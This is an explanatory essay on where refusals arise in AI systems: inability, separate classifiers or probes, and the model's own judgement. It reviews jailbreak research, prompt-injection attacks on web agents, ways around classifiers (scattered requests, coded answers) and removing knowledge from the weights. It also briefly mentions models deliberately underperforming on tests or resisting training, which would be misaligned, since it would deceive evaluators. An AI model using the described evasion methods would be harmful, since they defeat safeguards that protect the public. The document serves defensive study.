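# Where refusal happens: safety from inability, from filters and from understanding

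## From a request to a refusal: the three places it can stop

Companies that offer AI chatbots and similar systems try to keep them from helping with serious harm, such as making weapons or breaking into computers. When a user asks for that kind of help and does not get it, there are three possible reasons. The system may be unable to do the task, a separate filter may have stopped the exchange, or the model, the part that writes the answers, may have recognised the harm in the request and declined. A refusal is any response in which the system declines to help, whichever part caused it. A system that tries to help and fails has not refused, but a test that counts only harmful answers will record the same result for a failure and a refusal.

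### The parts of a deployed system

The model is one component of an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A safety test of ChatGPT therefore tests all those parts together.

In a system with a full set of safeguards, an input filter checks each request first. The filter is a classifier, a model that labels text as allowed or not allowed, and is separate from the model that answers. Input filters often target attempts to get round a provider's rules, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI.

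A request that passes the filter reaches the model, whose behaviour comes from two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, and picks up broad knowledge that can include chemistry and computer security. Post-training then shapes what the model does with that knowledge. People or automatic checks rate its answers, and the training rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Developers also devise their own attacks and train the model to withstand them. Refusal comes from this second stage, but developers don't train all of it deliberately. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety framework in which one developer reported that its models tend to refuse malicious requests even without any training data aimed at safety.

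Much of post-training consists of fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. People other than the developer can also fine-tune a model. A hospital might fine-tune it on medical images, and someone with bad intentions might fine-tune it on examples of compliance with harmful requests.

An output filter checks what the model writes. *Refusals and fallback*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a current system in which classifiers can decline a request before the model produces any output, or cut the answer off midway. Customers can also set up a fallback that passes a flagged request to another model, sometimes a less capable one, instead of refusing it. The service then keeps a record for about an hour of which model answered, and sends later turns of the same conversation straight to that model.

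Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, point out that the interface returns the same "refusal" signal for a classifier's block and for the model's own refusal, although these are different events. A tester who records only that signal will not know which one occurred. A further field can name the policy area of the classifier that fired, but it is sometimes empty.

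Everything so far assumes that the developer runs the system. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and retrain the weights, which are the numerical parameters set during training. Someone who runs such a model on a private computer can leave out the filters and fine-tune the model to stop refusing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that the developer cannot recall the copies.

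The three reasons for a safe outcome correspond roughly to the places where developers intervene. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, lists pre-training data filtering and post-training as model-level safeguards, and monitoring and access control as deployment-level safeguards. Removing dangerous material from the training data is meant to leave the model unable to fulfil a harmful request. Post-training is mostly meant to make the model recognise harm and decline, while monitoring works from outside the model.

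### Jailbreaks and how evaluators count them

A jailbreak is an input designed to get help the developer wants the system to withhold. CNAS's think-tank briefing *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) explains that it typically wraps a forbidden request in extra text that tricks the system into answering. A jailbreak is universal if the same text works across many different requests. Anthropic defines jailbreaks as ways to get past a model's safeguards and counts classifiers among those safeguards, so an attacker may have to defeat a filter as well as the model's training.

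To measure how well a system resists misuse, evaluators send it harmful requests, many of them disguised, and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that yield harmful help according to a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for keywords, or another language model.

The figure depends on much besides safety. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of tries matters, using a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 tries at each request, and the other had one. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

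Errors by the judge distort the figure too. Let α be the true share of attempts that yield harmful help. Let TPR be the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The rate that the evaluator can expect to measure is then

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues show that two systems can have measured rates of harmful help of 46% and 60% even when both give it in exactly half of all attempts and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates differ because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems' answers. If a system never gives harmful help (α = 0), its measured rate equals the judge's false positive rate (FPR). Answers in which a model makes things up are known to trigger false positives, so a model that is safe only because it cannot do the task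 may be wrongly scored as harmful.

### Encoded requests and three ways to fail

A small experiment shows the three kinds of safety side by side. Failure First, a research programme on attacks against AI systems, tested eight models on 64 jailbreak scenarios drawn from six phases of jailbreak history between 2022 and 2026. The models ranged from one with 1.5 billion parameters to the large commercial models of early 2026. The programme published the results in February 2026 as *Capability Does Not Imply Safety*. Twelve of the scenarios hid a harmful request in a code or cipher, so a model had to decode the text before it could comply.

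Two small models, which the researchers ran on their own machines without a filter, mostly could not decode the text. *What happens when you test a 2022 DAN prompt*, a companion article from Failure First, reports that in seven of ten trials these models made up a harmless message and presented it as the decoded one. Anthropic's service blocked ten of the twelve encoded requests before they reached Claude Sonnet 4.5. A version of GPT-5.2 for programmers decoded every request, stated what was being asked, and declined.

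The small models illustrate safety from inability, in which no harm results because the system cannot do the task even when it tries. The blocked requests illustrate safety from filters, in which a component separate from the answering model blocks or reroutes the exchange. GPT-5.2 illustrates safety from understanding, in which the model recognises what the user is asking for and declines for that reason.

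In the pilot study, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful help in none of five encoded trials, but it complied in three of five trials with older role-play jailbreaks in plain language. Its clean record on the encoded requests is therefore unlikely to come from a firm habit of refusing, which supports the earlier reading of the small models. Five trials of each kind are very few, though, and the amount of data for the other models is uneven. The three commercial models faced all 64 scenarios, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 supplied seven usable answers and the full-size DeepSeek-R1 only one.

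Those seven answers produced the report's most striking number, which Failure First has since withdrawn. The original version gave Llama-3.3 an attack success rate of 85.7% on jailbreaks that try to exploit a model's step-by-step reasoning, and presented this as a sign that larger models can be easier to attack. But the judge used keyword searches and was influenced by the style of the answers, so it counted a long, helpful explanation as a success for the attacker even if nothing in it was harmful. The researchers then collected 20 to 25 answers from each of eight models and used a judge that looked for usable harmful content. Llama-3.3's rate fell to 8%, and rates across the eight models ranged from 4% to 17%, with no statistically significant link to size.

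Failure First reports the same fault elsewhere in its data. The keyword judge marked 75% of GPT-5.2's answers and 34% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's as harmful, while a language model acting as judge found almost no harmful answers from either. By the formula above, those percentages are almost entirely false alarms. Over a larger set of 1,154 answers, the overall rate fell from 36.2% to 15.9% after a language model rechecked the keyword judge's verdicts. The keyword judge also made the opposite error, scoring one answer as a refusal because it contained the words of a refusal, although there was harmful content between them.

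Failure First still maintains that safety follows a U shape, in which small models are safe because they can do little, the leading commercial models are safe because their developers invested heavily in safety, and the models in between are dangerous. The corrected numbers give that idea little support. The models also differ in training, filtering and safety spending, so size alone cannot explain the pattern. The researchers also did not systematically check the new judge against human labels. The experiment is best read as illustrating that three different things can happen to the same kind of request, since it cannot establish how often each happens.

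### What makes a part the gate

It is fairly easy to see where an exchange stopped, but that may not be the part of the system that kept it safe. A gate is the part that, if changed while everything else stayed the same, would turn a safe outcome into a harmful one.

The idea fits in one line. Let C be 1 if the system can do the task and 0 if it cannot. Let P be 1 if the filters let the exchange pass, and A be 1 if the model goes along with the request. Harm needs all of them, so

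H = C × P × A.

If exactly one of these is 0, changing it makes H equal to 1, and the part it stands for is the gate. If two are 0, no single change leads to harm. (Real filters and models let some versions of a request through and stop others, so each letter describes one exchange and not the system for all time.)

By this standard, the encoded requests leave several questions unanswered. The block on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that P was 0 but not what A was, because the model had no chance to decline. Measuring A would require switching off the filter and resending the request. GPT-5.2 could read the request, since it decoded it, but testing whether it could have written accurate instructions would take a helpful-only version, one without refusal training. The small models could be given the decoded request in plain text. The role-play trials come close to this for DeepSeek-R1, but they used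 different requests. Failure First made none of these changes, so its sorting of the models is a reasonable inference about the gates, not a measurement of them.

Ordinary safety reporting has a similar gap. Tests run before a developer adds safeguards show what a model can do, and tests run afterwards show whether the safeguards work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* reports that most AI companies publish only one of the two. A low score on a test run after safeguards are added may reflect strong safeguards or a weak model.

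The small DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 all had an attack success rate of zero on the encoded requests. A model that learns to decode the text loses the protection that inability gave it, while a filter outside the model may be unaffected. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty ways to control AI systems in use, concludes that fine-tuning removes the enforcement measures inside a model, while controls on the surrounding platform can persist. A new disguise might get a request past the filter and still leave it facing a model that understands it. Systems with equal scores can therefore be unequally safe, because each of these changes may raise the attack success rate of one system but not another.

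## Safety that comes from inability

Safety from inability means failing despite a real attempt. A model that declines has shown nothing about what it could have done. Ability and willingness vary separately, which gives four combinations. ("Willing" means only that the system goes along with the request.)

| | Able to do the task | Not able to do the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Willing** | Harm, unless a filter stops the exchange | Safety from inability |
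| **Unwilling** | Safety from understanding, if the model declines because it recognises the harm | No harm, and no single change would produce it |

A small model with refusal training may refuse harmful requests that it also lacks the ability to carry out. Its refusals can look like sound judgement, but if someone trained them away, the model would try the tasks and fail.

A failed attempt is also weaker evidence of inability than it seems. How well a system does depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out its full ability through better prompts, tools, repeated tries or further training. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, point out that developers can prove a system has a dangerous ability by getting it to succeed once, but a failure may only mean that they used the wrong prompt or that the system deliberately performed below its real ability. Siddiqui, Triantafillou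 and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, note that existing tests show only that an ability did not appear, and list certifying its absence as an open problem. A claim of inability should therefore always come with a description of the elicitation that was tried.

### Web agents that start a task and don't finish it

Some systems are safe because they happen to lack the ability to do harm. A web agent is a language model connected to a browser that clicks, types and completes tasks on websites for a user. Anyone who can post on a site the agent visits can leave instructions there, hoping the agent will follow them. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. The harmful request comes from a stranger rather than from the user.

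In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on private copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The attacker could post like any other user but could not alter the site. The 21 attack goals included deleting the user's project and changing the email address on the user's account. The researchers separately recorded whether the agent left its own task to follow the attacker's instructions and whether it reached the attacker's goal.

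Depending on the model, agents began the attacker's task in 16% to 86% of tests and finished it in 0% to 17%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rates for both, finishing about one in five of the attacks it started. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began the task in half of its tests and finished it in 3.6%. Evtimov and colleagues called this "security by incompetence" and warned that more capable agents might be less secure unless developers added protections.

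Inability does not explain all of the gap between starting and finishing the attacker's task, though. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *ANGLER*, about a similar gap in their tests, that an agent may also drop the attacker's task halfway and go back to its own. The attacks in WASP were also simple and written by hand. *MUZZLE* (2026) describes an automated method that looks for better places on a site to plant the instructions and adapts the attack to them. On goals that both methods cover, its attacks reached the end 86.7% of the time, against 20% for WASP's fixed templates. The comparison favors the new method because its designers chose goals on which it had already succeeded, but it shows that some of the failures under WASP's templates came from weak attacks rather than a lack of ability.

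Later agents are able to finish harmful tasks. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tests whether text on a website can make an agent damage or leak files on the user's own computer. GPT-4o often got lost before it reached the page with the attack, which would have counted as safe behaviour, so one version of the test placed agents directly on that page. Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out 42.9% of the attacks there, and across all agents, attempts were more common than successes. Claude 4.5 Opus carried out 83% in a version where agents had to find their own way from the start, which should be harder. Its successor, Claude 4.6 Opus, had stronger defences against injected instructions but still carried out 50%.

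In the newest results, attack success rates are low for a different reason. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, ran GPT-5.6-Luna on 42 tasks adapted from WASP. Attacks succeeded in 7.1% of the tasks, well within the range from 2025, but the agent also completed 97.6% of the users' own tasks. On 65 harder tasks, where the attacker presented the harmful step as necessary for the user's task, the attack success rate rose to 38.5%. Since the agent could carry out that many of the harder attacks, it must mostly have ignored the attacker's instructions on the easier tasks rather than tried and failed to follow them.

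Huang and colleagues' comparison of eight models supports this reading. When their attack placed a tempting button or link on a page, the agent running on GPT-4o clicked it 74.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two newer models were able to do what the attackers wanted, since they completed about a third of the attacks that arrived in the user's own instructions instead of on a web page. In the table's terms, these agents have moved from willing and unable to able and mostly unwilling, at least when responding to strangers' text on web pages.

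In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated successful defence from lack of ability by pairing each attack with a harmless twin that requires the same operations on the same kind of page. They counted a successful defence when an agent completed the twin but not the attack, and a lack of ability when it completed neither. They compared several harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a browser.

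Wu and colleagues' figures imply that out of every hundred attacks on a harness called Agent-E, about 12 succeeded, defences stopped 49, and 39 failed because the agent could not do the task. For Skyvern 2.0, the numbers were 36, 49 and 15. A test that counted only successful attacks would make Agent-E look three times as safe, although the two harnesses defended against the same number of attacks. When Wu and colleagues leave out the tasks that an agent could not do, the attack success rates rise to 20% and 42%. Agent-E still does better, but nobody knows how it would respond to the other 39 attacks if it became able to carry them out.

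### Removing an ability on purpose

Developers can also create inability deliberately. The most direct way is to leave dangerous material out of the pre-training data, which makes the missing knowledge fairly hard to restore by retraining. But each combination of permitted subjects then needs a separate model. A company that wanted to provide virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models.

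In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same effect from one training run, using a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Most of the team works at the research company AE Studio, which carried out the project with Anthropic.

A language model consists of a stack of layers, each with a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds several much smaller blocks, or modules, beside the main block in every layer, one for each sensitive field. Training on a batch of text then depends on the label of the text:

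- If the text is general, the model predicts it with the main block, and training adjusts the general weights. Now and then the program also switches on a random module, so that the model learns to work with or without it.
- If the text is about virology, the model predicts it with the general weights and the virology module together. Training always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the general weights only some of the time. The modules for other fields stay off and learn nothing.

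Since the virology module receives more of the corrections from virology text, most of the specialised knowledge collects there. After training, the developer can delete the module. If h is the signal entering a layer, E₁ the main block and E₂ to E_N the modules, the layer's output is

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h),

where each m is 1 if the module is present and 0 if it is not. With four modules, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models.

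Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from sensitive text. In the experiments, however, the general weights learned from about 30% of the sensitive batches in the smaller experiment and 50% in the larger one. This makes the model better at the subject when the module is present, but it also lets some of the knowledge into the general weights, which can't be deleted.

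To measure the result, the researchers compared each model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. The compute ratio is the fraction of its training that the baseline needed to predict a given kind of text as well as the model did. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the fully trained baseline, and 0.5 means it matches the baseline halfway through training.

The first experiment used a model with 26 million parameters and two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including encounters with aliens, stood in for sensitive fields. The table compares GRAM with data filtering, which required training five separate models, and with MaxEnt, a method meant to make a trained model unlearn a subject. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a small sample of stories on topics it was not supposed to know.

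| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM and filtering are almost indistinguishable, while MaxEnt mostly hid the knowledge, since a little fine-tuning brought nearly all of it back. But 0.77 is still far from zero. A model that has never read a story about aliens can predict one fairly well, because other children's stories teach it most of what it needs. After removal, a model knows roughly what it would have known if it had never seen the topic, which may still be a fair amount.

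In the second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens from each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on general text, the fields it kept and the fields it removed, and it used a fifth of the training compute. It also resisted fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from the removed fields roughly as well as filtering did.

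GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training text had no labels. The compute ratio on removed fields was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. A filter that relies on labels lets unlabelled virology papers through as general text, and the whole model learns from them. GRAM switches on all its modules for unlabelled text, and the virology module seems to absorb most of the virology content. That explanation still needs a direct test. The result matters in practice because no developer has perfect labels for the whole internet.

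Finally, the researchers repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology as the only sensitive field kept. Larger models fell further behind the baseline on the removed fields. Fine-tuning also recovered less, partly because the fine-tuning sample stayed the same size while the training data grew. These ratios are relative, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. This is a serious limit for safety, because what an attacker can do depends on how much the model helps, not on how far it trails another model.

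GRAM is still a research result. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can help with a real task, and none of the models went through the post-training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and says it may never do so.

### The inability argument in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues explain the main kinds with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant, because the robber is in jail, or because the robber does not steal. They call these inability, control and trustworthiness, and they correspond roughly to inability, filters and understanding here. (A fourth kind, deference, relies on the word of a credible AI adviser.)

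The inability argument is that a system could not cause a catastrophe even if the developer removed every restriction and published the weights. It has six premises, all of which must hold.

1. *A red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, has worked out how someone could use the system to cause the harm.* One possibility is that a terrorist asks a chatbot for detailed instructions for a biological weapon.
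2. *The red team has designed safe substitute tasks, such that a system that fails them could not carry out the real plan.* For the biological weapon, Clymer and colleagues suggest a set of related questions, with 50% correct answers as the threshold. The premise fails if someone can do real damage with a system that scores lower.
3. *The system fails the substitute tasks even after fine-tuning on them.* Testers can do the tasks themselves and train the system on their solutions, so this premise is fairly easy to check.
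4. *Fine-tuning reliably brings out what the system can do.* This is the least well understood premise. The training examples may be too few or too similar, the training may go wrong, or the system may be able to solve the task in a way that the examples do not show. A very advanced system might even resist the training.
5. *The system will remain incapable for as long as it is in use.* It might learn from its users, or other people might train it further if the weights are public.
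6. *The red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as the people who would really try, and as the system itself.* No red team will think of everything, and new techniques for getting more out of a model keep appearing.

Clymer and colleagues address the uncertainty in these premises with a margin of safety. If a system fails even much easier versions of the substitute tasks, a better prompt or a new tool is less likely to make it dangerous. They consider the argument strong when the margin is large, and cite GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they expect the argument to fail before AI can automate half of all cognitive work in a major economy, because a system that useful would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) likewise predict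 that developers of more advanced systems will need other arguments.

### Knowledge from outside the weights

A model can use information in its prompt as well as what is in its weights, but GRAM and the inability argument both treat ability mainly as something in the weights. A user could paste in a technical article, or the model could find one with a search tool. The model might also work out a missing step from general biology and chemistry. Siddiqui and colleagues regard this as a basic obstacle to any guarantee, since a model may be able to use harmless facts to rebuild dangerous knowledge it has lost.

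The objection most weakens the premise that the system will remain incapable while in use. Clymer and colleagues consider a system that trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers steps it did not know before. A developer could detect that by retesting the system periodically. But a document in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so the system would show the same inability if the original test were repeated. Evaluators should instead give the system search tools and the best relevant documents that an attacker could plausibly find, and check whether it still fails. Roland and colleagues did not test GRAM in this way.

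Their results on scale give evidence both for and against the objection. In the removed fields, filtered models fell further behind the baseline as model size increased, which suggests that general text is a poor substitute for text about a specialised subject. Yet larger filtered models still did better in those fields than smaller filtered ones, so the rest of the training must supply some of the ability.

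How much the objection matters also depends on the attacker. Someone who can find and recognise the right article already has some of the expertise they wanted from the model. Inability therefore probably protects better when the missing knowledge is scattered or unpublished than when a single public document contains it.

### Capability control as a separate goal

Siddiqui and colleagues think that developers should treat limiting dangerous abilities as a separate goal from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, because a request that is fine in a classroom may be unacceptable elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control would set limits that hold in every context. For example, detailed advice on making a human pathogen more lethal would be off limits no matter who asked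 or why.

Capability control in their sense is much broader than inability. It includes changes to the training data, refusal training and filters around the finished model, and they want developers to combine all of these because each fails in a different way. They also distinguish removing an ability from suppressing it, and only removal produces inability. Refusal training usually suppresses an ability, and even methods meant to remove one can leave traces that later training revives.

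Siddiqui and colleagues discuss the objection that removal is futile because knowledge in a large model may be so spread out and interconnected that nobody can take out the dangerous part without damaging the rest. People need virology to make vaccines as well as weapons, and Anthropic concedes that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for GRAM or filtering to separate. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that imperfect removal is still worthwhile because it increases the resources an attack requires, and most attackers have limited resources.

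The reply is reasonable, but it concedes much of the original claim. Roland and colleagues define capability control as making an ability impossible to elicit, even for an adversary, and then defend it as making the ability difficult to elicit. The experiments with GRAM support only the weaker claim. The researchers chose their fine-tuning sample to represent an attacker with limited means, and they expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power would recover part of the missing ability, even from a model trained on filtered data.

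GRAM also casts doubt on the demand for limits that ignore context, since its purpose is to make virology knowledge available to some users and not to others. This is safer than leaving the decision to the model because the operator decides who gets the module, and a user cannot change that decision by telling the model a story.

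## Safety that comes from separate filters

A filter can keep a system safe even when the model can do harm and wouldn't refuse to, because the filter can block an exchange regardless of the model's answer. How much a filter catches depends largely on how much of the exchange it checks and how much computing power the operator will pay for.

### What each kind of filter reads and costs

The simplest filter blocks any message that contains a word on a forbidden list. This takes very little computation, but it doesn't account for what the message means. The filter lets through harmful requests phrased in other words or another language, and it blocks a chemistry teacher's message that happens to include a listed word. The keyword judge that Failure First used to score answers had the same weakness.

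A moderation classifier learns from examples labelled safe or unsafe, so it can recognise a harmful request that contains no forbidden word. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) mentions Meta's Llama Guard and the content filters that Microsoft and Nvidia offer to their customers. Such a classifier typically judges a request or an answer, and the operator has to run this second model on everything it checks. A new kind of harm also requires new labelled examples.

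If the developer trains the classifier from a written constitution, a language model generates the training examples by following the constitution's rules. To cover a new danger, the developer changes the rules and generates the examples again. Running the classifier takes about as much compute as running any other classifier of the same size.

An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request that led to it. This helps when neither looks harmful alone, but the classifier has to keep checking as the answer grows, which takes more compute if the classifier is large.

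A probe is a small classifier that reads the answering model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation, rather than the text. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. The operator needs access to the model's internals, which customers who rent the model over the internet usually lack.

### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that Anthropic has since built on. Its constitution lists both what a system may help with and what it may not. For chemical weapons, the permitted topics include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the restricted topics include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list matters because a classifier that learned only from restricted topics would block too many harmless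 questions.

The researchers turned the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A helpful-only model wrote requests for every category in the constitution, and then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. Another language model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
2. The researchers varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.
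3. A helpful-only model received descriptions of known jailbreaks and came up with new attacks, some of them spread over long conversations.
4. The researchers added ordinary harmless requests and answers, which they had collected from contractors and not from customers.

They used the data to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the request, and also learns to block attempts to set up a code for the answer that only someone who had seen the request could read. The output classifier reads only the answer. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops writing if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as it is written, without waiting for a check at the end.

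To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on this, and very probably more than 3,000. Participants got some harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Nobody got more than six answers at a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's.

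The prototype refused far more often than later versions, so the researchers trained a new pair of classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. These increased refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In an automated test on jailbreaks held out of the training data, the system refused more than 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. Nothing else changed between the two conditions, so the classifiers account for the refusal in at least 81 of every 100 attempts.

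The paper's two best-known results thus come from different filters. One filter withstood thousands of hours of human attack but refused too much for everyday use. The other was practical enough to use but had faced only an automated test with a fixed set of jailbreaks, which is easier to withstand than people who adapt their attacks each time they are blocked.

### Reading the request and the answer together

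A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input classifier by splitting it into pieces and scattering them through a longer harmless text. They could also have the model answer in coded language, which the output classifier could not always interpret because it never saw the request.

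Disguises of this kind make the model's answers worse, since the model has to handle the disguise as well as the task. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of them correctly under normal conditions, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

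The researchers' remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then checks the answer alongside it, in batches, as the model writes. Scattered pieces often become recognisable once the model starts to put them together, and coded language is easier to interpret next to the instructions that define it. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the two separate classifiers.

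Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computing needed by splitting the work into two stages. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about a tenth, to a larger and more accurate classifier. Because a first-stage flag only triggers a second check, the small classifier can err toward flagging without annoying users. This system needed 5.4 times less computing than the single exchange classifier, although the updated second-stage classifier alone gave a threefold saving. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first classifier checks for sensitive topics such as biology instead of signs of a jailbreak.

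### A probe as the first stage

In the final version, a probe replaces the small classifier. For each token, it computes a score

z = w · a + b,

where a is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and w and b are numbers learned in training. A high score means that the exchange looks harmful. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion.

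Training such a probe is harder than it looks from the formula, because each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score while the exchange is still going on. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless sentences before one turns to weapons and the other to homework. Because one of the two is labelled harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to rate their shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful.

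The researchers dealt with this by giving some tokens more influence on training than others. Let z̄ₜ be the average score over the 16 tokens up to position t. The weight of that position is

weightₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ),

where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. Positions with low scores get very little weight, so the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless even if the conversation later turns bad. A high score in a harmless conversation gets a lot of weight, and training corrects it strongly. The averaging keeps one odd token from stopping an answer.

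Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. It caught almost as many harmful answers as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The final system therefore runs the probe on everything and sends an exchange to the Haiku-based classifier when the probe's score is high. For those exchanges,

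final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

The researchers also paid people to look for jailbreaks in each of the four designs. They set eight questions about weapons and recorded a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

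| Design | Computing, relative to the first design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and easy to verify, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, although their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

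The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and the only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. But one success is too few to estimate a precise rate. If every attack query had the same small chance of success against the first design and the last, and there were 14 successes in total, the last design would still have ended up with one or none about 15% of the time. The tests also differed in other ways, since the researchers replaced four of the eight questions during testing and changed the rewards, and the designs guarded different versions of Claude.

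Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning an attack that gets all eight answers. The one high-risk vulnerability got at least six, which makes it universal under the definition they give elsewhere in the paper, where an attack only has to work on a majority of the questions. Nobody in the paid programme got all eight answers from the two-stage classifier design either, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. One group's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore not a reliable guide to what a more skilled group could do.

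### Whether "pattern filter" is a fair name

The name "pattern filter" fits a word list, which reacts to the surface of a text and ignores its meaning. It doesn't fit the newer classifiers, which are language models and respond to meaning in much the same way as the model they guard. Sharma and colleagues' training data contain the same request in several languages and many wordings, so a classifier that relied on particular words would do badly on them. An exchange classifier also has to use the request to work out what a coded phrase in the answer refers to.

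Classifiers count as filters because they are separate from the answering model. An operator can replace a classifier or change its threshold without retraining the model, but can also remove it by mistake. A story that gets the answering model to help won't necessarily get past the classifier, which only scores the exchange for harm.

Probes are the least clear case because they read the answering model's own activations. If the model has recognised that a request is about a weapon, a probe may detect this even when the model goes on to help. The probe then uses the model's understanding, but the decision to block still comes from outside the model. If the operator switched the probe off, the model would write the same answer and the user would receive it, so by the test of the gate a probe is a filter. It is less independent than a classifier that reads text, though, because it works only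 with the model whose activations it was trained on.

### What a weaker filter cannot guarantee

A filter is usually much smaller than the model it guards, since few operators would pay to run a second model of the same size on every message. Ball and colleagues ask whether a filter like this could ever be guaranteed to catch every harmful request. Their main theorem shows that for some models it could not. It rests on four assumptions:

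- **The filter runs much faster than the model.** Ball and colleagues argue that an operator who had a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could simply use it in place of the model.
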